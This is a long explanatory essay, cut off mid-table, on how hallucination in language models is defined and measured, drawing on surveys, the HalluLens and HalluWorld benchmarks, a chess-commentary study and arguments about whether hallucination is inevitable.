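# Hallucination in language models and the difficulty of measuring it in open-domain text

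## What hallucination means and what an evaluator must decide

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement in a language model's output. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing; ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on one. A wrong birthday stated with confidence is a hallucination, and so is a summary that changes a date in the article it condenses. To call either one wrong, an evaluator needs a reference to judge it against, which might be a public register for the birthday and is the article itself for the summary.

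*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a more favourable sense and described software that filled in missing detail in an image. Machine translation researchers then used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Summarisation researchers adopted it next, and as models grew more capable, people began to use it for fluent falsehoods of any kind, with or without a source document. The older senses are still in use, which is a large part of why two careful people can read the same answer and disagree about whether it contains a hallucination.

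### Why fluency is no sign of truth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the training text. Further training on sample answers and human ratings turns the model into an assistant. Many products also run a web search and add the findings to the text that the model continues, but the model still writes its answer one token at a time.

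A language model learns many facts from the text people write, but it learns grammar and tone far more reliably, because every page shows them, while a particular fact may appear once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chat systems for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, one with Harvard and 2005 and another with MIT and 2007, but none had the right title or year.

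Their explanation compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text half and half with random false ones, and uses the model as the sorter by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

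where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ is a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. No sorter can pick out the true birthday of a person whose birthday never occurred in the training text, so errors in writing have to follow. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if every sentence in the data was true. The result concerns only those base models. As the same paper points out, a program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

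Hallucinations are hard to catch from the prose alone. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied machine summaries of BBC news. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and mentioned Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary was grammatical and on topic, but it called Khan a "former London mayor". Newer models have made such errors harder to see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, cite work in medicine and law where even experts struggled to pick out the false statements.

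### One right answer, or none on file

An evaluator who knows a person's birthday can easily check a model's answer by comparing it with the correct date. The only complications are formatting and how to treat abstention, when the model declines to answer. Open-domain text, meaning free-form writing on any subject, has no list of right answers and no single source to check against.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, includes both short questions and long-form prompts, which allows a rough comparison. The short questions ask, for example, who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The researchers generated each question and its answer from a Wikipedia page, and a judge model (a language model that decides whether another model's statements are correct) compared the reply with the stored answer. Its verdicts on hallucination were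 95.56% accurate. The long-form prompts ask, for example, for a description of the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A stored answer isn't enough to check such a reply, so the software splits it into claims, the smallest statements that can be judged true or false on their own. It then finds Wikipedia passages relevant to each claim and has a judge model rule on it. The results matched human judgment in 76.8% of cases. The lower figure for long-form replies is what one would expect, but the two percentages come from separate checks, so the gap between them is only indicative.

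Part of that gap probably exists because a chain of steps has more chances for error. The rest is harder to remove through engineering. A paragraph about a cyclone may contain a true detail that no encyclopedia records, a reasonable guess about crop damage, and a remark about the island's mood that nobody could confirm. Zhang and colleagues identify the lack of an authoritative source as the main difficulty with factual errors, since many databases could serve and choosing the right one for a given prompt is itself hard.

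### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The oldest distinction in the field, from Maynez and colleagues, sorts unsupported passages in summaries by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination takes names or ideas from the source article and misrepresents them, as with the promotion of Sadiq Khan. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article does not contain.

Ji and colleagues defined the two terms in the wording that most later work repeats. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a summary's claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article mentions trials but not China. These definitions do not quite match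 those of Maynez and colleagues, who class the line about Khan as intrinsic because the article does not confirm that he had been mayor. Under the later wording, that would make it extrinsic.

Other authors have changed the meaning of "extrinsic" further. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, while Bang and colleagues use it for output inconsistent with the training data. A published figure for extrinsic hallucination therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

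Extrinsic statements can also be true, and summaries written by journalists offer evidence of this. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and had three trained annotators examine five one-sentence summaries of each, four by machines and one by the article's journalist. They counted a summary as hallucinated when all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. By this measure, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries were hallucinated, within the range for the four systems (73.1% to 79.3%). The BBC sentence introduces the article, so it often includes facts, such as the year of an election, that the body never repeats. The journalists did much better on intrinsic hallucination, with a rate of 7.4% against at least 16.9% for every system. When the annotators checked the machine summaries against Wikipedia and Google, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The researchers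 presumed the journalists' additions to be true and did not check them. The overall rate therefore did not separate the journalists from the systems, and the difference between their extrinsic statements appeared only when these were judged against something other than the article.

### Faithfulness, factuality and a disputed taxonomy

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied input, and factuality is agreement with real-world facts. In *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024) show that the two can conflict, using a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that copies the misprint is faithful but factually wrong, and correcting the title makes the summary factual but unfaithful.

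Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a widely cited taxonomy on these two terms in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They argued that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination no longer suited general-purpose assistants, which often have no source text to work from. The examples below come from the survey.

| Family | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong entity | Thomas Edison invented the telephone (it was Alexander Graham Bell) |
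| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong relation | Edison invented the light bulb (he improved existing designs) |
| Factuality | Fabrication, unverifiable | Building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" |
| Factuality | Fabrication, overclaim | The tower is widely recognised as the start of the green architecture movement |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate a question into Spanish, the model answers it in English |
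| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The text puts the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region, the summary in mountain ranges |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | From 2x = 8 the model concludes that x = 3 |

The scheme is useful as a checklist, but its boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. The claim that Edison invented the telephone could be a wrong entity or a wrong relation, depending on which word one would correct. The claim about the Parisian tiger is classed as unverifiable on the grounds that no such animal existed, but many readers would call it false. Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations differently, into conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, and with established facts. They count everything unverifiable as a factual conflict to keep the standard clear, but admit that many researchers would exempt things like a proposed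 idea for a research paper.

Bang and colleagues object more fundamentally to both surveys, arguing that hallucination and factual error are separate problems because they call for different references. Factuality has to be checked against an authority outside the model, which changes as the world does and may be controversial. Hallucination, they say, is inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the prompt, so a false answer that agrees with the training data should not count. Huang and colleagues elsewhere use the claim that Edison invented the light bulb as an example of a misconception that models copy from their training text. That claim is a hallucination in their taxonomy but would not be one under Bang and colleagues' definition.

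Some theoretical work defines hallucination solely by reference to the training distribution. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework, due to Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that can appear in a document from that distribution. Under this definition, a model trained on a corpus drawn from Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true.

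In practice, the objection changes little about the verdict on a single claim. An outside evaluator can hardly search everything a model learned from. Bang and colleagues instead assume that Wikipedia was part of the training data of most advanced models and check answers against its pages, as a test of factual accuracy would. A claim that a model learned from a newspaper but that Wikipedia lacks will then look like a hallucination, even though the training data support it. Kalai and colleagues add that if the training text contained only truths, a false statement could not have any grounding in it. The two definitions can therefore disagree about a falsehood only where the training text is wrong or out of date.

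The objection has more effect on the choice of questions. Bang and colleagues leave out tests about very recent events, since a model cannot be inconsistent with data it never had. They count refusing to answer a question covered by the training data as a fault separate from hallucination. They also ask about animals, medicines and businesses that do not exist, so any description is invented. These are good reasons for stating the reference and choosing questions to suit it, but they do not show that anyone can yet measure hallucination separately from factual error in open-domain text.

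### The decisions behind a measurement

A small invented example makes the difficulty concrete. The clinic and its director do not exist.

> Source: The Aldmoor clinic opened in Leeds in 1998. Dr Osei directed it until 2010. It treated 4,000 patients in 2009.

> Answer: The Aldmoor clinic opened in Leeds in 1998. Leeds is in northern England. Dr Osei directed the clinic for twelve years. By 2009 it was one of the busiest in the city. It closed after she left.

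Readers who mark the unsupported parts of this answer will disagree about some of them. A reader who knows England may accept the sentence about Leeds, while a stricter one may mark it as unsupported because the source contains no geography. The twelve years, the busy clinic and the closure are more open to dispute, and who is right depends on rules that nobody has given the readers yet.

The most basic of those rules fixes the reference. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that includes a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state its reference, which part of that reference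 is relevant to the prompt, and a conflict policy that determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. The evaluator can then judge each claim true, false or unknown.

An evaluator must also choose the support relation, meaning how closely a claim must connect to the reference to pass. The strictest choice is entailment, where the claim must be true if the reference is true. A looser rule also accepts defeasible inferences, which are reasonable conclusions that further information could overturn. Maynez and colleagues exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article, but they give as an example of an intrinsic hallucination the phrase "President Obama" in a summary of an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

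An evaluator also needs a rule for claims judged unknown, because that rule can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and a retrieved document states that it has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that Freedstadt lies on the eastern coast and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues judge the two claims about Freedstadt false and the population claim unknown. They don't define unknown claims as hallucinations, so they count two of the three claims, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule would count all three because it includes any claim that nobody can verify.

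The evaluator must also decide whether people or software will judge the text. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators and ran two pilot studies before the main evaluation. Software is cheaper, but its scores need checking against human judgments. In the same study, scores from a program trained to recognise entailment had a correlation of 0.43 with human verdicts on faithfulness. The correlation was below 0.2 for ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

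An evaluator may judge a marked phrase, a claim, a whole answer or a conversation, and dividing an answer into claims already involves interpretation. Liu and colleagues warn that the division must preserve hedges, so that "X is likely true" does not become "X is true". They also count an entire answer as hallucinated if it contains a single false claim. Under that rule, the Freedonia reply counts as one hallucinated answer rather than as two claims in three.

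Finally, the evaluator must decide how to turn the verdicts into a score. The usual measures are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the items a system produced that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have produced that it did produce. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high.

Nobody has a complete list of what an open-domain answer should contain, so evaluators have to choose a target for recall by convention. Bang and colleagues use 32 supported claims as the target for their long answers. Against that target, a hypothetical cautious answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 4/32, or 12.5%, and an F1 of about 22%. A longer answer with 28 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 70%, a recall of 87.5% and an F1 of about 78%, even though twelve of its claims are unsupported. Precision,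 recall and F1 are also used to test hallucination detectors, where the items are the claims that the detector flags. High precision then means that most of the flagged claims were hallucinated, but it doesn't measure how often the model that wrote the text was right.

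## The reference against which a claim is judged

An evaluator chooses a reference before making other decisions, and Liu and colleagues build a formal definition of hallucination around that choice. The formal definition is useful mainly because one can apply it to awkward cases and see which part of it determines the verdict.

### The definition in symbols and in words

The definition begins with a reference world:

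W = (S, H, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world. H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions, earlier conversation and logs. R is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together. In chess, a state is a board position, a history is the list of moves that led to it, and R is the rules of chess. For a news summary, the states come from the facts in the article.

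For each input x, a view function V(W, x) picks out part of that world, and P is the conflict policy that ranks the sources. The reference world and the policy give a truth function for every claim c:

T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then y contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y). That is, a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false according to the chosen reference, after the evaluator has resolved any disagreement between sources.

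The simplest reference world is a list of correct answers. A list is not enough for systems that take actions, because the truth of a claim such as "the agent can see the key" may depend on whether the agent has already opened a door.

The view function is the least settled part of the definition. In the formal statement it selects what is relevant to the input, but in the worked examples it means what the model can observe. In one example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without supplying any documents, and the model names Haruki Murakami. The view is empty, but the claim is still false because Jon Fosse won. The view therefore helps an evaluator understand the failure but doesn't determine the verdict. If the view had included Fosse's name, the model would have misread its source. Since it didn't, the model should have looked the answer up or abstained.

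The rules can also declare the reference complete. In another example, an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that the chief executive blamed supply chains. The model's summary says she praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues mark the praise false because it contradicts the article. Their rules for this example also treat the article as a complete description of events, so any praise it omits did not happen. Without that rule, a cautious reader might answer "unknown", since an executive can both blame supply chains and praise performance. An evaluator who treats the source as complete will therefore mark many extrinsic hallucinations false instead of "unknown".

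### Four hard cases

Suppose a document supplied to the model wrongly gives 1998 as the opening year of the invented Aldmoor clinic, while a public register correctly shows 1989. If the reference contains only the document, 1989 counts as false. If it contains both, the judgment depends on which source the policy ranks higher. In an example with retrieved documents, Liu and colleagues rank those documents above the model's memory. Under that policy, a model that silently corrects the date from memory has hallucinated. This is an odd result, but a company that wants an assistant to report what its own files contain might accept it. Liu and colleagues recommend telling the model which policy applies. A model can also avoid the problem by answering that the document gives 1998 and the register gives 1989, which is true under either policy.

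When a fact has changed, whether a claim about it counts as true depends on the date of the reference. Dr Osei directed the clinic until 2010. A model trained on text from 2009 and asked in 2011 who runs the clinic will probably name her, which is true according to a 2009 copy of the register and false according to a 2011 copy. For this reason, Liu and colleagues want open-domain references to carry a version, as a dated snapshot of Wikipedia does. Their definition counts the answer as a hallucination when it is judged against the 2011 copy, even though the model's training text predates the change. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, disagrees, giving the example of a learner who still believes that the capital of China is Chang'an, which he calls outdated knowledge.

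Whether a claim about fiction is true depends on which world the reference describes. The claim that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street is true if the reference describes the stories but false if it describes the real world. Adding "In the stories" makes the claim true against either reference, because it specifies which world the claim is about. The truth of some claims about fiction can never be known, such as a claim about the population of Freedonia if *Duck Soup* never gives it.

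When a question has a false premise, the verdict also depends on the policy for ranking sources. In the Freedonia example, the user's prompt places the country on the east coast, above New York. The retrieved document outranks the prompt, so the claim about the eastern coast is false. If the evaluator had ranked the prompt first, Freedonia would have counted as a real place whose capital no source gives, and the claim that its capital is "Freedstadt" would have been unknown rather than false.

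An evaluator can also miss a false premise. Asked why the Aldmoor clinic closed, a model may reply, "Because the funding ran out." The reply implies that the clinic closed without stating it. Even if the register shows the clinic is still open, an evaluator will catch the error only by adding the closure to the list of claims, C(y), so the verdict here depends on C(y) as much as on the reference.

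### Errors that the definition leaves out

Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucination from planning errors, where a system has the facts right but chooses a bad action, and from incentive errors, where a model is unsure but its training has rewarded confident answers.

Hallucinations are easy to separate from planning errors in one example, where an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) is on a payment page. The user tells it to click "Submit", but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent hallucinates when it tries to click a Submit button anyway, because its action implies that the button exists. An agent that read the page correctly but chose a poor way to complete the payment would have made a planning error.

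Incentive errors are harder to exclude. The formal definition covers only claims in the output, so a confident guess that turns out false counts as a false claim whatever the model's internal state. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu and colleagues accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Excluding these errors would require knowing what the model "knew", which an evaluator usually can't tell from the text. It would also remove a large share of what most people call hallucination, since Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tests that reward guessing over abstention. It is better to use the formal definition and treat the cause of each error as a separate question.

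Abstention doesn't fix every failure either. If an agent overlooks a real Submit button and says it cannot see how to continue, it has made no false claim, but the payment still doesn't go through.

### HalluWorld: a reference with nothing missing

Most of the disputes above arise because the reference is incomplete or open to choice. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) removes these disputes by building small worlds in which a program holds the full state. It then asks a model questions, called probes, and software marks the answers without a human or a judge model.

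The benchmark has three environments:

- **Gridworlds.** These are simple game maps with rooms, doors, keys and coloured objects, and in some levels fire, floods or a river that carries things along. There are 33 levels and 839 probes.
- **Chess.** There are seven kinds of probe and about 350 questions.
- **Terminal tasks.** The reference is the state of a Linux file system during real software work, and the model sees 30,000 to 60,000 characters of terminal output. There are 529 probes from 110 tasks.

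The probes fall into five categories. Perceptual probes concern something visible in the current observation. Memory probes require tracking across earlier observations. Causal probes concern what an action would lead to. Uncertainty probes test whether the model recognises the limits of its evidence. Compound probes combine several of these skills. Chess has no uncertainty probes, because the board always determines the answer.

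To make a chess probe, the software takes a position from a pool of puzzles on the website Lichess and plays 14 random legal moves from it, so that the model can't rely on a familiar opening. It prints the board as an eight-by-eight grid of letters and states whose turn it is. In perceptual probes, the model must judge whether one piece can capture another, whether an attacked piece has a defender, or whether a piece is "hanging" (attacked and undefended). For the capture questions, the software favours tricky cases where the answer is no, such as a piece that seems able to capture but is pinned to its king. In causal probes, the model must judge whether a side would be in check after one or two proposed moves, or how many pieces would lose all their defenders.

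Two tests give the model the moves of a chess game without showing the board. In one, the model receives 25 to 88 moves and must say how many of one side's pieces the opponent captured. In the other, it receives more than 40 moves in standard notation and must give any legal next move, in a position that allows only a few. A chess program computes the correct answers.

Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, Qwen3-30B and Kimi K2.6. They ran some models in "thinking" mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three of them.

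| Environment and model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Grid, Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Grid, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| Chess, GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | none | 0.0 |
| Chess, Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 22.7 | 2.1 | 48.0 | none | 6.0 |
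| Chess, GPT-4o | 51.3 | 91.7 | 53.0 | none | 90.0 |
| Terminal, GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal, Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 39.4 | 9.4 |
| Terminal, GPT-4o | 35.2 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 39.6 |

How often a model hallucinates depends on the environment and the type of probe. GPT-5.5 almost never failed an uncertainty probe in the gridworlds but failed nearly a quarter of them in the terminal. It failed causal probes more often in the gridworlds than in the terminal. Averaging these results would hide most of what the benchmark found.

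The chess results make it unclear what "hallucination" covers here. GPT-5.5 got about one in 348 chess questions wrong (0.3%) with thinking, and 48.3% wrong without it. The perceptual probes in chess are yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o's error rate of 51.3% is close to what random guessing would produce if the two answers were equally common. A model that has to answer without working through the position seems to be failing to calculate rather than inventing anything. The same is true of some gridworld probes. When asked to count the blue balls in a crowded room, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 14 and GPT-4o answered 15. The definition counts these mistakes as hallucinations because they produce false claims, but few people would think of a miscount when they read that a chatbot hallucinates.

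Thinking sometimes increased errors. In the gridworlds, Opus 4.6's error rate on causal probes rose from 20.1% without thinking to 25.2% with it, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states, but they didn't test this.

### Varying the view and the policy

A complete reference lets researchers change one component and hold the others fixed, which is very hard to do with ordinary text. Liu and colleagues presented gridworlds either as a written list of objects or as a map drawn in characters. GPT-4o's overall hallucination rate was 6.8% with lists and 13.6% with maps. The difference is large, though the comparison is slightly rough because the two sets of levels overlap heavily but are not identical.

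They varied the policy by adding sources that disagree. In one version of the chess test, the model also received the position as an FEN string (a standard one-line code) in which two pieces had swapped places. The printed board was the authority. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. Several weaker models improved, probably because some probes had no printed board, and a board with two pieces out of place is still far better than none. GPT-4o failed 90% of the legal-move questions when it had only the move list and 46% when it also had the faulty code.

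Liu and colleagues also conclude that models consistently trust written testimony over what they observe, but the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. In one gridworld level with an accurate notice board, Opus 4.6 failed 42.0% of probes with the board and 28.4% without it. Across the fifteen model configurations, however, the board lowered the failure rate for eight and raised it for five. Levels with notice boards that give false information support their conclusion better.

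The terminal results also need some caution. GPT-5.4 wrote those probes from records of the file system, and the researchers kept the ones it had rated fully answerable and difficult. The marking is mechanical, but a language model wrote the questions and correct answers, so the reference is less independent than the chess board. The uncertainty category is also broader than its name suggests. In one published probe, the question is whether a script trained a model on a given data file. The script only counted the samples in the file and saved an untrained model, so the right answer is that the evidence contradicts the claim. A model can fail such a probe without having failed to abstain.

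### Free text about a complete world

HalluWorld's probes have short answers in a fixed format. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also used a complete reference but let the models write freely. They asked each model to act as a chess instructor and explain a move to an intermediate player. The model received only the move and the position as an FEN string, unless it also had access to tools.

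The test set has 325 pairs of positions and moves: 75 from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess*, 50 from an annotated study of the 2026 Candidates Tournament, and 200 from positions where a program that imitates human players predicts a mistake. For the textbook and tournament positions, the researchers extracted the main points from expert commentary, and human players reviewed those points.

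Software splits the commentary into statements, then splits each statement into separate claims, adding the full sequence of moves so that each claim makes sense alone. A judge model, GPT-5.4, then checks the claims. It must call at least one of more than 15 chess tools, which can list legal moves, find the pieces attacking a square, play out a variation or get an evaluation from the chess engine Stockfish. One statement contained three claims about a queen's move to e4, that it centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an entry along the e-file. The tools showed that the queen had moved to the centre but didn't attack b4, and that a pawn on e5 blocked the file. Because only one of the three claims was right, the statement failed. Finally, the judge compares the statements with the experts' points to measure coverage.

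Hebbar and colleagues sort the errors into five categories:

- **Board comprehension:** a piece on the wrong square, or a file called open when something blocks it.
- **Legality:** a move or sequence that nobody could play.
- **Quality evaluation:** a judgement of a move's strength that the engine contradicts.
- **Tactical reasoning:** a threat that doesn't exist, or a "forced" reply when good alternatives remain.
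- **Other:** anything that fits none of these.

Most of the small open-weight models' errors were about where the pieces were or which moves were legal. Qwen3-8B, the weakest, got 55.5% of its checkable claims wrong, and Qwen3-32B got 44.1% wrong. The stronger models usually gave the pieces' current positions correctly but made mistakes about them after several imagined moves.

Four models also wrote commentary with access to the tools. In the table, each pair of figures goes from no tools to tools.

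| Model | False claims | Expert points covered | F1 for spotting bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5% → 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2% → 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 60.9% | 22.2% → 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 30.1% → 57.2% | 23.3% → 64.3% |

Under the formal definition, the tools widened the models' view and left the reference unchanged. The large improvement in spotting bad moves is less impressive than it looks, because Stockfish supplied the labels and the tools let the models query Stockfish. Hebbar and colleagues accept that this mainly shows that the models can use engine evidence. Although the models could consult almost the entire reference, the judge still marked between 7.5% and 14.4% of their claims false. Board and legality errors largely disappeared, and most of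 the remaining errors were tactical. GPT-5.4 also covered no more of the experts' points than it had without tools, so better access to facts did not help it identify the ones worth mentioning.

### The judge still has to read

Judging a claim requires interpreting the text even when the reference is complete. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the statements without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge 69% to 83% of the time, while pairs of players agreed with each other 73% to 91% of the time. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts but only 14% to 57% of its "correct" ones. The judge had marked only about 15 statements in the sample correct, so the figures for those are uncertain, but they suggest that the published error rates are too low.

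The tools make the judge much better. On 29 statements that all four players had confidently marked wrong, the judge missed 21% of the errors with tools and 48% without. An older method that asks a language model for an overall rating did badly on the same kind of text. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 commentaries in which at least half the checkable claims were false, and the older method rated 39.8% of them at least four out of five for relevance.

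The remaining problem is mostly one of language. One commentary claimed that after a certain move White "cannot prevent" a knight from reaching b4. The tools showed that the knight could still get there after several replies by White, which supports the claim, but GPT-5.4 treated this as evidence against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a second judge, tested the obvious way to stop the knight, found that it badly weakened White's position, and accepted the claim. It interpreted "cannot prevent" as a chess player would, to mean that White has no good way to prevent the move.

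The choice of judge affected the rates too. Gemini's commentary had an error rate of 7.5% when judged by GPT-5.4 and 3.2% when judged by Gemini itself. GPT-5.4's commentary had an error rate of 9.5% when judged by GPT-5.4 itself and 12.8% when judged by Gemini, on the positions that both judged. Both judges ranked the three models they compared in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

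### What carries over to open text

A claim's absence from a reference is evidence against the claim only if the reference is complete. A chess position is complete in this way, since any piece not shown is not in play, but hardly any other subject has such a reference. If Wikipedia lacks a detail about Cyclone Bejisa, that means only that nobody has added it. An evaluator who treats Wikipedia as complete will label many true claims as hallucinations, while one who treats it as incomplete will have to mark many claims as unknown.

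Liu and colleagues say that for open-domain questions, an evaluator has to construct the reference from sources such as an encyclopedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines, and state its boundaries and version. They accept that the resulting test measures agreement with that reference rather than absolute truth. This is a sensible concession, but it means their definition makes hallucination tests more alike in form than in results. Two evaluators can follow it exactly, choose different references, and disagree about the same answer.

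HalluWorld's method generalizes better than its scores. Researchers can give a model a deliberately faulty document, or the same facts in two formats, and learn something about how it handles sources in general. GPT-5.5 scored 0.1% on uncertainty in the gridworlds, but we can infer very little from that about how often it will invent a detail in a biography, since the 0.1% didn't even carry over to the terminal.

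The chess commentary study is closer to ordinary writing, but it too sets aside claims that its tools can't check, such as a remark that a move creates "pressure", so its error rates cover only the checkable part of the text. Hebbar and colleagues limit their evidence to chess and say that using the method elsewhere would require a reliable mechanical check for part of the subject and expert annotation for the rest. Programming partly meets these conditions, since one can run the code or look for a file, but an essay on the causes of a war contains few claims that any tool could settle.

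### Does an open world make hallucination inevitable?

Xu goes further and argues from the lack of a complete reference that hallucination is inevitable. His argument has three premises.

Xu's first premise is that a language model is a mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from a finite set of examples. The second is that the mapping has to generalise, because no training set covers every input, and that nothing guarantees the result. He supports this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which he takes to mean that no way of generalising can be called better than another without some assumption about future cases. The third is the open-world assumption that an intelligent system must cope with unbounded space, time and tasks, so its past experience may not fit what comes next. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food at the same time every day, until the day it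 is slaughtered.

He then divides errors by their source. Changes in the world produce outdated knowledge, which he does not count as hallucination. False memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, is a Type-I hallucination and can in principle be corrected. False generalisation to new cases is a Type-II hallucination, which he considers inevitable.

The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that no finite experience can guarantee correct answers about everything, which is true of people as well. The lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain, and it doesn't establish how often failure occurs. Xu grants that the world cannot be wholly unstable, because nothing could learn in such a world, and once there is some regularity a learner can do much better than chance. He also cites Suzuki and colleagues (2025), who prove that the probability of hallucination can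 be made arbitrarily small with good enough data and algorithms. He replies, fairly, that their result assumes future cases resemble the training data. But part of his own argument depends on the future differing from the past, and he has already classed errors caused by change as something other than hallucination. That leaves only unfamiliar questions about a stable world to support his conclusion.

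A model can also decline to answer those questions. Xu makes this point against an earlier proof that hallucination is inevitable, by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), objecting that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. He rejects it as a way out of his own argument because, he says, nobody wants a machine that answers only what it has memorised. He points out that a system given 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. That is true, but the answer follows strictly from those two facts, so the example doesn't show that a model must also answer when its evidence leaves the matter open.

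Xu argues that a hallucination detector has to generalise to new cases just as the original model does, so it will also make mistakes. The same applies when a model decides whether to abstain. It will sometimes answer confidently when it should have declined, and no amount of past testing can rule that out. A system is therefore very unlikely to be useful across an open range of subjects without ever stating a falsehood.

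Some error therefore seems unavoidable for any system with limited experience and unlimited tasks. Hallucination is unavoidable only if the system must also keep giving substantive answers. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a refusal contains no false claim, so a model that refuses everything never hallucinates, though it would be useless. Xu concludes that hallucination itself is unavoidable partly because he defines false generalisation as hallucination. His argument is most useful as a caution about measurement, since a judge model that checks open-domain text also faces new cases, and its accuracy on earlier test questions does not guarantee its accuracy on new answers.

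## Where legitimate inference ends and invention begins

The invented answer about the Aldmoor clinic contains five claims based on a three-sentence source. According to the source, the clinic opened in Leeds in 1998, Dr Osei directed it until 2010, and it treated 4,000 patients in 2009. Four of the five claims go beyond the source in some way. The measured hallucination rate for this answer can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how far the evaluator lets an answer go beyond its source before counting the added material as hallucination.

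### A scale of support

The table's rows go from the strictest kind of support to no support. Each percentage is the hallucination rate for an evaluator who accepts the claims in that row and every row above it, and rejects the rest.

| Degree of support | Example | Claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
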